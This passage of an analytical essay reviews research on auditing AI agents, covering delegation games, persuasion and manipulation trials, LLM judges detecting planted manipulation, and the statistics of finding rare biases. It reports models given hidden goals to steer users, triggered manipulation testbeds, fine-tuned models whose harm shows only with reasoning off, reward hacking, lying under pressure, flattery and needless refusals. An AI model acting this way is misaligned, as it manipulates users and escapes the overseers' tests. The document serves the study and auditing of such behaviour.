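The dictator game result conflicts with Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025). Their participants divided $10 with a stranger and could involve ChatGPT, though this made the experiment much longer. About 35% involved it, and they gave significantly less than the others. Self-selection probably doesn't explain the difference, because people with generous dispositions were more likely to involve ChatGPT. ChatGPT only carried out the transfer, by telling the recipient about a payment code. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that people used it to shed responsibility for a selfish choice. Someone who has to write an agent's rules for giving can shed less responsibility, which may explain why the two experiments found opposite effects.

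Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that cooperation and group success both rose in a group game when participants programmed agents to play for them. A program keeps to its owner's plan even when a person playing round by round might stop contributing because others held back. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise interprets such agents as a form of commitment.

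A later experiment shows a drawback of that commitment. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, put 460 people into groups of four and gave each person 40 coins. If a group paid 80 coins into a common account over ten rounds, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 50% chance of losing it. A player who pays in 20 coins keeps 20 if the group reaches the target. If nobody pays anything, each player can also expect to keep 20 (0.5 × 40). Groups do worst when they just miss the target. If a group stops at 78, its players have 20.5 coins left on average and can expect to keep only 10.25.

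When players could pay 0, 2 or 4 coins a round, groups using agents paid in more than groups playing in person, but they did not reach the target more often. When players could pay any whole number of coins from 0 to 4, groups playing in person succeeded 91% of the time, and groups using agents succeeded significantly less often. People playing in person can make up a small shortfall in the last round. The agents could respond to other players' contributions and switch strategy at a preset point, but their owners could not correct them during a game. An agent built on a language model can adapt as it plays, so it might avoid falling just short of the target, but it would also lose some of the commitment that comes from fixing a strategy in advance.

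### How counterparts treat an agent

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond when ChatGPT may be deciding for the other player. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five two-player games in which ChatGPT could decide for one player, who kept the winnings. Delegation was random in some treatments, and in others the player chose whether to delegate. Under *transparent delegation*, the counterpart could choose one action in case a human decided and another in case ChatGPT did. Under *opaque delegation*, which here means only that the counterpart could not see whether the player had delegated, they had to choose a single action for both cases.

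Dvorak and colleagues combined the counterparts' decisions into an index, with higher values for choices that tend to raise payoffs. With random takeover, the index averaged 0.69 when people knew they faced a human decision and 0.65 when they knew they faced ChatGPT. The gap was wider, 0.71 against 0.63, when the other player had chosen to delegate. Across these treatments, people trusted a human 74% of the time and ChatGPT 62%. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 56% of the time with a human and 49% with ChatGPT.

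When people could not tell who was deciding, the index was 0.71, with no sign of a drop. They said in a questionnaire that they expected others to delegate, but they still acted as if they faced a person. Players delegated 38% of their decisions when the counterpart would know and 41% when the counterpart would not. (The preprint, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), gave 42% and called the measure a welfare index.) The increase is small, but it suggests that some players expected a penalty for delegating openly.

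One player can gain even when the index falls. In this prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors get 3 each, while a lone defector gets 8 and the cooperator 1. ChatGPT always cooperated. If the counterpart cooperates 56% of the time, the counterpart earns 0.56 × 5 + 0.44 × 8 = 6.32 on average, and the principal, who delegated to ChatGPT, earns 0.56 × 5 + 0.44 × 1 = 3.24. If the counterpart cooperates 49% of the time, as people did with disclosure, the counterpart earns 6.53 and the principal 2.96. In this game, disclosure lowers the principal's earnings and slightly raises the counterpart's.

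Dvorak and colleagues used the 30 January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is very old by the field's standards. Its age matters a good deal for the payoffs, since a current agent might not cooperate every time. It also matters for detection, because newer models probably write more convincing reasons for their choices. A separate group of 647 people often recognised ChatGPT's written reasons but could rarely tell its choices alone from human ones. The model's age matters less for how counterparts treated ChatGPT, because they saw none of its choices while they played, though people's opinion of AI in general could have changed since then.

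A more recent experiment used only human players, so model quality could not affect the results. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people in the United States bargain in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, at least two players had to agree on how to split 12 points. The screen presented each opponent as human or AI, and players did not know how they themselves were presented.

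In mixed groups, players presented as AI earned £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players presented as human. Part of the gap came from exclusion, as "AI" players joined 83.5% of the final agreements and "human" players 88.2%, but Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of it to worse terms within agreements. The bias also showed in the opening offers, where a "human" player facing one opponent of each kind offered the "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4. There was little sign that the gap changed over the ten rounds.

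The penalty was £0.148 a round in groups told that the AI acted for a person and £0.160 in groups told that it acted independently, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People therefore seem to make little allowance for the person an agent acts for, even though that person bears the loss.

Whether an agent is labelled as a human or an AI matters less in some settings. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) had groups of three people and one program contribute to a common pool, with the program presented as either a human or an AI. Cooperation followed the group's behaviour rather than the label. Players saw only anonymous totals, so they could not treat the AI worse than the people, as a bargainer making separate offers can.

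### What this does to the case for disclosure

A company has a commercial reason not to have its purchasing agent identify itself as an AI, because its customers may get worse deals if the agent does so. This may partly explain why so few agents have a documented practice of disclosure. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that transparency rules, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, can backfire unless something else, such as rigorous independent testing, also raises public trust.

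This argument considers only payoffs, but counterparts evidently also care whether they face an AI. Those who would act differently if they knew lose that choice when the AI is concealed. The finding that concealment did no harm also depends on how ChatGPT played. If the hidden agent always defected, as GPT-5 Nano nearly always did in Affonso's games, a counterpart who took it for a person and cooperated 56% of the time would earn 0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 3 = 1.88 on average. Cooperating 49% of the time would earn 2.02, and always defecting would earn 3.

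A label reading "AI" would help this counterpart only slightly, because the label is the same for an agent that always cooperates and one that never does. Supplier B also could not learn from it that an agent favours A. The label would be more useful if it included the agent's measured tendencies, but neither Dvorak and colleagues nor Godazgar and colleagues tested such a label.

### Changing minds in conversation

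An agent that advises people can influence them by argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

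Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their average rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points behind the AI.

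The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to do it, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims predicted most of the differences in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted those differences less well, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making false claims.

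The effect extended to behaviour. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence relative to the comparison group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in opinion faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but many people talk to the same assistant every day, and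 the study did not include repeated conversations on one topic over months.

The AI systems in these experiments had instructions to persuade, so the results show how persuasive they can be but provide little evidence of how often an assistant pushes a view that nobody asked it to push. They do show that an assistant's persuasiveness depends on more than its weights. Limiting both the length and speed of the AI's replies made it about 4 points less persuasive, so a company that lets its assistant write longer and faster replies may make it more persuasive without retraining it.

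### Changing what a group settles on

People also pick up words and habits from those around them without anyone trying to persuade them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24 describe an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, random pairs described the figure separately, then saw each other's descriptions and a similarity score. AI agents made up 0, 12.5, 33.3, 50 or 75% of the group, and participants did not know whether a partner was human.

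Agreement did not rise or fall steadily with the number of agents. Chen and colleagues measured it by the average similarity of the final descriptions, which was 0.695 in the all-human group. It was 8% higher with three agents, 23% lower with eight, 14.5% lower with twelve, and about 4% higher with eighteen, at 0.725. With three agents, the agents tended to move towards the humans' way of describing the figure, although with so few agents the difference was not statistically reliable. From eight agents upwards, the humans moved further towards the agents than the agents did towards them.

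The groups also settled on different kinds of description. The group with three agents described a scene, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with eighteen listed parts, with words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Most of the first group's descriptions were comparisons with real things, and almost none of the second's were.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of the final vocabulary came from the agents, adjusting for the size of each side so that an equal contribution per head would give 50%. When agents made up a third of the group, their share was 60.7%, which means each agent contributed about one and a half times as much as each human. The agents' share of ideas, measured by clusters of similar descriptions, reached 100% in the group with eighteen agents.

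The agents began with similar descriptions because they ran on the same model, and they changed them less than people changed theirs. A person moving between random partners kept meeting similar phrasing and drifted towards it, without any agent having to argue for it. Small biases shared by copies of a purchasing agent add up in a similar way, but here the agents' shared phrasing also spread to people.

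Instructions could also change the agents' influence. When Chen and colleagues told agents in a group that was one-third agents to stick to their own wording, agreement fell by a further 9.6%, but the ratio of the agents' influence on ideas to their influence on words more than doubled. A smaller model from the same family stuck to its wording less consistently and had less influence.

Participants were unhappy with agreement on the agents' terms, and endorsed the final description less in the group with eighteen agents than in the group with three. Asked afterwards about particular exchanges, people in the groups with up to twelve agents were less willing to adopt a description they believed came from an AI. Chen and colleagues regard this reluctance as protective and argue that hiding an agent's identity suppresses it. Disclosing that identity may therefore cost principals money in bargaining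 but help people in a group keep their own conventions.

The experiment is too small to support these conclusions firmly. The reported sample sizes imply that only one group was tested at each proportion of agents, and the last group had only six humans, so the dip in the middle could reflect the peculiarities of one or two groups. All the agents came from one model family, Qwen. Nobody had a stake in how to describe the figure, and people might hold out longer over a hiring criterion or a political term.

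### Attempts to influence and actual influence

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so a developer would prefer to count the manipulative passages in the model's output. That count would be enough if more attempts at manipulation reliably had more effect on people. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested that assumption on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

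Two groups of participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them to one side. For one group, the system prompt told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. For the other, it didn't tell the model to manipulate, and it told the model not to deceive. A third group read cards with one-sided information instead of talking to the model. Akbulut and colleagues then checked whether participants had changed their opinion and whether they would act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

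A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model without those instructions. However, none of the policy outcomes differed significantly between the two conditions. Both did better than the cards at strengthening opinions, reversing them and getting signatures.

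Results on the other topics were mixed. On investments, instructions to manipulate made the model better at strengthening an existing preference but not at reversing one. On supplements, they made it better at reversing a preference. Without those instructions, the model strengthened existing preferences less than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative behaviour does not consistently predict its success.

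That conclusion rests mainly on the policy conversations, the only ones in which they counted the techniques, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that there was none. The 8.8% figure also does not measure the model's propensity in ordinary use, since even the milder prompt gave it a hidden goal. Still, the result fits well with what Hackenburg and colleagues found. If persuasion depends mostly on the number of claims, the techniques may add little to a conversation that already contains many arguments.

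Counting manipulation attempts can therefore lead an auditor to overestimate or underestimate a model's influence. A model may often appeal to fear without changing its readers' minds, or change many minds with a long list of one-sided facts and no appeals to fear. Attempts are still worth measuring separately, because developers can measure them before release and because, as Akbulut and colleagues argue, manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their judgement whether or not it succeeds. But an auditor has to measure changes in people's opinions to learn how an agent affects them.

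### What a test of the model leaves out

The cheating experiments show how much a model test can miss. Humans and language models both reported die rolls honestly when told to, so an auditor who tested only honest instructions would find nothing wrong. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4o obeyed 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79%. To estimate the number of false reports, the auditor also needs to know how many principals would ask for full cheating. In the study with written instructions, 55 of 390 people, or 14%, did. If 1,000 people delegated the task and 14% asked for full cheating, GPT-4o would produce about 138 fully false sets of reports and Llama 3.3 about 111, while human agents who obeyed 40% of the time would produce about 56. These totals could change considerably if people set a profit dial instead of writing instructions, even with the same model.

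The results also depend on the audience. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue. Akbulut and colleagues found that results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of the 24 comparisons they made. Auditors who test an assistant on British volunteers could therefore misjudge its influence if its users are mostly Indian.

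Simulated users would be cheaper, but Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often with simulated users than with real people. Simulation can therefore distort even the count of manipulation attempts. In trials with real people, researchers cannot ethically expose participants to serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements and small bonuses, so it remains uncertain how people respond when their savings or health are at stake.

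If the purchasing agent places the million toss-up orders itself, its 52% preference for supplier A gives A a lead of 40,000 orders. If it only recommends a supplier, and buyers follow the recommendation half the time and otherwise split evenly between the two suppliers, A's share is 0.5 × 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 51%, and its lead is 20,000. If a redesigned screen leads buyers to follow 90% of the recommendations, the lead grows to 36,000. A test of the model alone would show the same 52% preference in all three cases.

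## Why output tests miss small or rare tendencies

An auditor who sees only an agent's outputs can judge them one at a time or count them and look for a pattern. Judging them individually works when a single output reveals the tendency, such as when the agent invents a credential. Counting can reveal a bias that no single output shows, but it takes far more outputs than most tests collect, and the auditor has to know what to count.

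### Judging one reply at a time

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how well language models detect manipulation in other models' replies. They use *hidden intention* to mean a covert pattern in a model's output that steers what users believe or do. The term refers to the effect of the replies and doesn't imply that the model has a purpose. They sort hidden intentions into ten categories, drawing on research into persuasion and influence.

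The test replies came from two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2 3B, combined with instructions and simple rules that produced manipulation only on a chosen topic, so each reply had a known intended label. Each category of manipulation had two such topics. For commercial manipulation, one set-up promoted Mercedes whenever the user asked about cars, and the other promoted Lenovo whenever the user asked about laptops. ChatGPT wrote 400 prompts per category, 4,000 in all, half of them on the trigger topic. Three people checked a tenth of the replies, and their majority verdict matched the intended label in 87.5 to 100% of cases, depending on the category.

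Ten language models then acted as judges. In one condition, the judge read a description of the category and decided whether the reply showed it. In the other, it had only a general instruction to look for manipulation, like an auditor with no particular suspicion. GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the manipulative replies when told what to look for and 20% when not told. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 missed 22% and 52%. The results for GPT-4.1 by category were as follows (all in per cent):

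| Category | One of the two set-ups | Missed, told | Missed, not told | False alarms, told | False alarms, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Evasive answers about AI | 23 | 96 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Authority bias | False credentials on legal questions | 3 | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| Safetyism (needless refusal) | Refusals to discuss pizza | 1 | 32 | 24 | 25 |
| Simulated consensus | Invented agreement about fasting | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
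| Unsafe coding | Flawed Python code | 6 | 28 | 34 | 12 |
| Commercial manipulation | Promotion of Mercedes | 32 | 4 | 13 | 32 |
| Political manipulation | Extremist views on immigration | 2 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Selective personalisation | Mirroring the user's views on electric cars | 20 | 17 | 0 | 34 |
| Emotional manipulation | Guilt about food | 16 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Disinformation and bias | False claims about China | 12 | 2 | 10 | 25 |

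Strategic vagueness accounts for most of the rise in GPT-4.1's misses. Across the other nine categories, it missed about 10% when told what to look for and 12% when not told. Not being told had a broader effect on false alarms, which rose from 10% of clean replies to 19%. Among the other judges, o3 flagged only about 3.5% of clean replies when not told what to look for, but it missed more in every category except commercial manipulation. Claude Opus 4 missed just 2% of the manipulative replies but flagged 66% of the clean ones.

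Commercial manipulation is the category closest to the purchasing agent's lean, and GPT-4.1 missed more of it when given a description. So did o3, which missed 64% with a description and 44% without, and the newer GPT-5.4, which missed 51% with one and about 14% without. Perhaps a plain recommendation of a Mercedes did not look like the undisclosed sponsorship and decoy options that define the category, since in any one reply it could be a reasonable opinion.

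Srivastav and colleagues also gave three judges all ten descriptions at once. GPT-4.1 then missed only 9%, but it flagged 29% of clean replies. GPT-5.4 missed 18% and flagged 21%, and o3 missed 33% and flagged 13%. With no description, GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 (10% against 19%) but missed more (27% against 20%). The newer model changed the balance between the two errors without clearly reducing both. Stronger models have appeared since, and two OpenAI models are weak evidence of a trend.

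Srivastav and colleagues consider these conditions favourable to the judges, because the manipulation was overt and fitted into a single exchange. The scoring may have been harsh, since a judge could be marked wrong for noticing a different kind of manipulation from the intended one. That might explain some false alarms, but not why o3 missed half of the planted cases.

### When most conversations are clean

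Half of the on-test replies were manipulative, and the proportion in real use is probably much lower. This affects *precision*, the share of flagged replies that are really manipulative. By Bayes' rule:

precision = (detection rate × prevalence) / (detection rate × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

GPT-4.1, when told what to look for, detected 88% of manipulative conversations and falsely flagged 10% of clean ones. If half of all conversations are manipulative, about 90% of its flags are correct (0.44 / 0.49). If only 1% of 100,000 conversations are manipulative, it flags 880 of the 1,000 manipulative ones and 9,900 of the 99,000 clean ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. For at least half to be correct, its false alarm rate could be no higher than about 0.9%, or about 0.09% if only 0.1% of conversations were manipulative.

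Low prevalence also changes which judge is most useful. Without a description, o3 had the worst score of the ten on the balanced test. At 1% prevalence, its precision would be about 12%, compared with 8% for GPT-4.1 with a description, but it would still miss half of the cases.

Even at a precision of 8%, the flags are useful, because a flagged conversation is eight times as likely as a random one to be manipulative. People could review all 10,780 flagged conversations in about 360 hours, at two minutes each. A second judge with the same error rates would leave 774 real flags and 990 false ones, a precision of 44%, but only if its errors were independent of the first judge's. Models trained on similar text are likely to share some of their errors. The 10% false-alarm rate is also uncertain outside the testbed, since a request to convert inches to centimetres contains little that a judge could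 mistake for manipulation.

### Counting the purchasing agent's orders

Even an excellent judge cannot detect the purchasing agent's 52% lean from a single order. The auditor has to count the agent's choices across many orders.

Suppose the auditor runs *n* toss-up purchases and works out A's share. With an even-handed agent, the share varies by chance around 50%, with a standard error of 0.5/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a lean when the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the agent really chooses A 52% of the time, the share varies around 52%. For the test to detect this lean 80% of the time, 52% must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off. The gap of two percentage points must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors:

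0.02 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so √n = 70 and n = 4,900

With only 100 orders, the standard error is 5 points, and the test would detect the 52% lean about 7% of the time. It would wrongly flag an even-handed agent almost as often, 5% of the time. Halving the lean to 51% raises the number of orders needed to about 19,600, while a lean of 60% would need only about 200.

An auditor can run 4,900 simulated purchases cheaply, but the calculation assumes that each choice adds independent evidence. If the agent's preference varies from part to part, 49 requests for each of 100 parts provide less evidence than one request for each of 4,900 parts. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, cites work by Miller showing that standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same items can be more than three times the naive figure. Offsetting a threefold increase in standard error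 takes nine times as much data.

Many behavioural tests are much smaller than this. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured the smallest shift a careful test could detect in two open models. At the same 5% level and 80% power, it was about 3 to 11 points for a test with 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, and 11 to 23 points for a test with 35 questions about harmful requests. Both tests would usually miss a two-point shift.

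Showing that an agent shifts people's choices by two points takes even more participants. The auditor doesn't know how often people would choose A without the agent, so they need a control group to estimate it. The share choosing A is then uncertain in both groups. With *n* people in each arm, each making one choice, the standard error of the difference is about 0.71/√n. For 2.8 standard errors to equal 0.02, each arm needs about 9,800 participants, or 19,600 in total. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people across all their manipulation experiments. If people followed only half of the agent's recommendations, the shift would be one point and each arm would need about 39,200 participants. Measuring each person before and after the conversation can reduce these numbers, but that works better for opinions than for one-off purchases.

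### What a clean record can rule out

A test may contain no case of a rare tendency. When a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an auditor who has seen no case can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, a standard tool in drug safety. If an auditor finds no case in 3,000 tests, the rate could still be about 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 cases a day for an assistant that holds a million conversations a day.

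*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, advises readers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harm before they reported none. In output tests, thoroughness depends partly on how much the judge misses. If GPT-4.1 is the judge, and people check its flags and confirm none, its 20% miss rate without a description raises the upper limit from 0.1% to about 0.13%. For strategic vagueness, where it missed 96%, the limit rises to about 2.3%.

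An auditor also has fewer relevant tests when asking about a particular group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug-safety evidence, applies the rule to patients of one age or sex. If 150 of the 3,000 test conversations involve users in distress and none of those 150 shows a case, the true rate for such users could still be 2%. This matters for manipulation because, as Srivastav and colleagues point out, a model may answer most people neutrally and steer only those who seem vulnerable.

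The rule of three also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. If they are, its limit of 3/n on the overall rate holds even for a tendency that needs a trigger, because the trigger appears about as often in testing as in use. But if the purchasing agent always chooses A for orders above $50,000 and no test order is that large, even three million tests would miss the tendency, and the limit would not apply to real use.

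Detectors can depend on triggers too. Srivastav and colleagues trained simple text classifiers on one topic per category of manipulation, such as refusals to discuss pizza. The classifiers were highly accurate on that topic, but their accuracy fell sharply when the same manipulation involved another topic, such as plants.

Sometimes an ordinary setting triggers the tendency. Kaplan fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model's answers about self-interest were indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often. A company that tested the model with reasoning on and later turned it off to save money would have tested the wrong configuration. Kaplan deliberately induced this change in a small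 model, so the effect in commercial models could be much larger or smaller.

A small test can reveal more if it estimates the probability that each prompt will produce the behaviour, which may be above zero even if every sampled answer was harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calculates this probability for harmful answers. It uses the ten highest values to measure how the highest probabilities rise with the number of prompts, then extends the trend to a much larger number. Forecasts of misuse at 90,000 prompts, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, so it can't forecast the effect of a trigger that the test prompts never contain.

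OpenAI has tried to make the tests more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, stopped each one after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. AI graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. This comparison covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material, because those prompts tested nothing else.

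Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003%. By the rule of three, this is roughly the upper limit on the rate when no case is found in about 100,000 conversations. Forecasts based on real conversations were still sometimes inaccurate. For calculator hacking, OpenAI's name for one way of gaming the training reward, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the true figure was 35.2. The error came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Such differences could matter a great deal for a purchasing agent, which relies on catalogues and payment services. The main study also excluded business accounts and agents that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

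### Searching for many leans at once

An auditor rarely knows which lean to look for. The agent might favour A, large suppliers, domestic suppliers or whichever name comes first in the list. If the auditor tests for 100 possible leans at the 5% level, an agent with none of them will produce about five false findings. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is over 99%. When Kaplan compared 40 models or configurations with themselves on the self-interest questions, 2 of the comparisons were significant, about as many as expected by chance.

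The auditor can divide the 5% significance level among the 100 tests, so that each must reach 0.05%. This keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%, but raises the number of choices needed to detect a 52% lean from 4,900 to about 11,700. If each possible lean must be tested on separate choices, the audit grows from 490,000 choices to about 1.2 million.

An audit needs less testing if it runs the first round at the 5% level and retests only the apparent leans on new purchases. On average, five false leans survive the first round and 0.25 survive the second, so about one search in four or five ends with a false finding. However, a real 52% lean passes both rounds only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). After a preliminary run suggested that self-interested answers had increased by about 18 points, Kaplan retested in this way on newly written questions and found an increase of 12 points.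 Some shrinkage is normal because the largest result in a search is usually partly luck.

### What unbiased advice would look like

The calculations for the purchasing agent treat 50% as the unbiased share, which is correct only because they assume A and B are equally good. If B charges 1% less but delivers a day later, the right share for A depends on how much a day is worth to the manufacturer, which the agent may never have been told. An auditor can test for bias without knowing the right share by swapping the suppliers' names in otherwise identical requests, a form of paired testing. If the agent is unbiased, the names should have no effect on which offer it chooses.

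Such a baseline is harder to find for advice. Srivastav and colleagues knew what a clean reply looked like because their testbed produced one whenever the trigger was absent. They acknowledge that there is no such comparison for a deployed model, and that what counts as helpful persuasion, suitable personalisation or manipulation depends on the user, the subject and the earlier conversation.

Srivastav and colleagues found examples of all ten categories in public models, which shows that such replies occur but not how often. Not everyone would agree that each example is manipulative. The researchers classify a reply about capital punishment as strategic vagueness because it refers to what "some studies suggest" without taking a position. But if the reply had argued for one side, another auditor might have called it political manipulation. This uncertainty also affects enforcement of the EU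 AI Act's ban on certain manipulative systems, which the researchers think requires better detection than current methods offer.

Without an agreed standard, auditors usually compare a model with a baseline, and their choice of baseline affects the result. Kaplan's unmodified Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests. A copy fine-tuned on correct medical advice refused 79%, and a copy fine-tuned on harmful advice refused 62%. The harmful advice lowered refusals by about 25 points compared with the original model, or about 16 compared with the copy trained on correct advice. Kaplan uses the second comparison to separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general. A customer deciding whether to replace the original model would care more about the first.

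Comparing two models has a similar limit. In the shopping study that Affonso cites, one model chose a particular fitness tracker 45% of the time and another chose it 6% of the time. About 20 purchases from each model would usually reveal a gap that large. They would not show which model was closer to what well-informed buyers would have chosen, and possibly neither was close.

### How far comparisons in bulk can help

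The poor results in *Unknown Unknowns* concern judgements of single replies, and its authors name audits across many interactions as a direction for future work. In bulk, even an unreliable judge can give a good estimate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this relation:

share flagged = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × prevalence

In the example with 100,000 conversations, the judge flagged 10.78%. An auditor who knows that the judge detects 88% of cases and falsely flags 10% of clean conversations can calculate the prevalence as (10.78 − 10) / (0.88 − 0.10), or 1%. This estimate is correct even though 92% of the flags are false.

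However, the auditor has to know the judge's error rates precisely. The same number of flags would imply a prevalence of about 2.3% if the judge's false-alarm rate were 9%, but zero if it were 10.8%. People would have to label about 3,500 clean replies to estimate a 10% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point. Feng and colleagues estimate the error rates from a small set of human labels and make their test stricter to allow for the uncertainty. They find that the test then has considerably less statistical power than it would if the rates were known exactly.

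Comparing two versions of a model with the same judge avoids part of this problem. Kaplan argues that the judge's biases cancel if they are the same for both versions, but they may differ if one version writes in a style that the judge tends to flag. The choice of judge can also matter. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that differences between three AI judges accounted for 44% of the variance on a safety benchmark, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Ignoring such sources of error made standard errors 53 to 70% too small in Messing's safety and ideology applications.

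*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that disagreement between judges adds error that no number of test items can remove. Adding judges does help, and Messing projects that using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

None of this affects the count of the purchasing agent's orders, since a program can record which supplier got each order without a judge. Bulk comparison is therefore most convincing for choices that a program can record, such as suppliers, prices or applicants. It is less convincing for flattery or one-sided advice, because someone has to decide what counts as a case.

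An overall count can hide a lean when it combines different kinds of decision. An agent that favours supplier A for bearings and supplier B just as strongly for gaskets could give each half its orders. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although two of the seven clearly did. A lean can also be confined to a small share of orders. If orders above $50,000 make up 4% of the total, and the agent gives all of those to A but splits the rest evenly, A's overall share is 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.5, or 52%. A random sample of 4,900 orders would probably reveal the lean, but the total would not show which orders caused it. An auditor who already suspected the large orders could test only those, and six in a row to A would be significant at the 5% level.

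## Why the agent's own account and its conduct under test are weak evidence

Finding a small bias can take thousands of test purchases, so an auditor may look for a shortcut, such as asking the agent whether it favours supplier A or reading the reasoning it writes before it orders. The auditor could also stage a few purchases, watch what the agent does, and assume that it behaves the same way in real ones.

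### Asking the agent

Models can sometimes describe a tendency they acquired in training. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuned models could describe their new behaviour although nobody had trained them to report it. So an agent fine-tuned on orders that all went to supplier A might report that it favours A. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) built on these experiments and found that a very small addition to a model's weights is enough to produce this ability. It also found that the internal patterns behind the ability differ between domains, so an accurate report about one tendency is little guarantee of an accurate report about another.

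Those experiments were a favourable test of self-report, because the researchers had just trained in a particular tendency and knew what to ask about. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied tendencies that nobody had planted, in 12 models from six developers. Their nine tests included demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. For each test, they measured how often a model showed the tendency in various situations and asked it to estimate those rates. In the flattery test, for example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, in each of several academic subjects. Llama 3.3 70B estimated 0% for every subject.

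A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the real rates, and 0 would mean no relation. The averages were as follows:

| Source of the estimate | Correlation with the model's real rates |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
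| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
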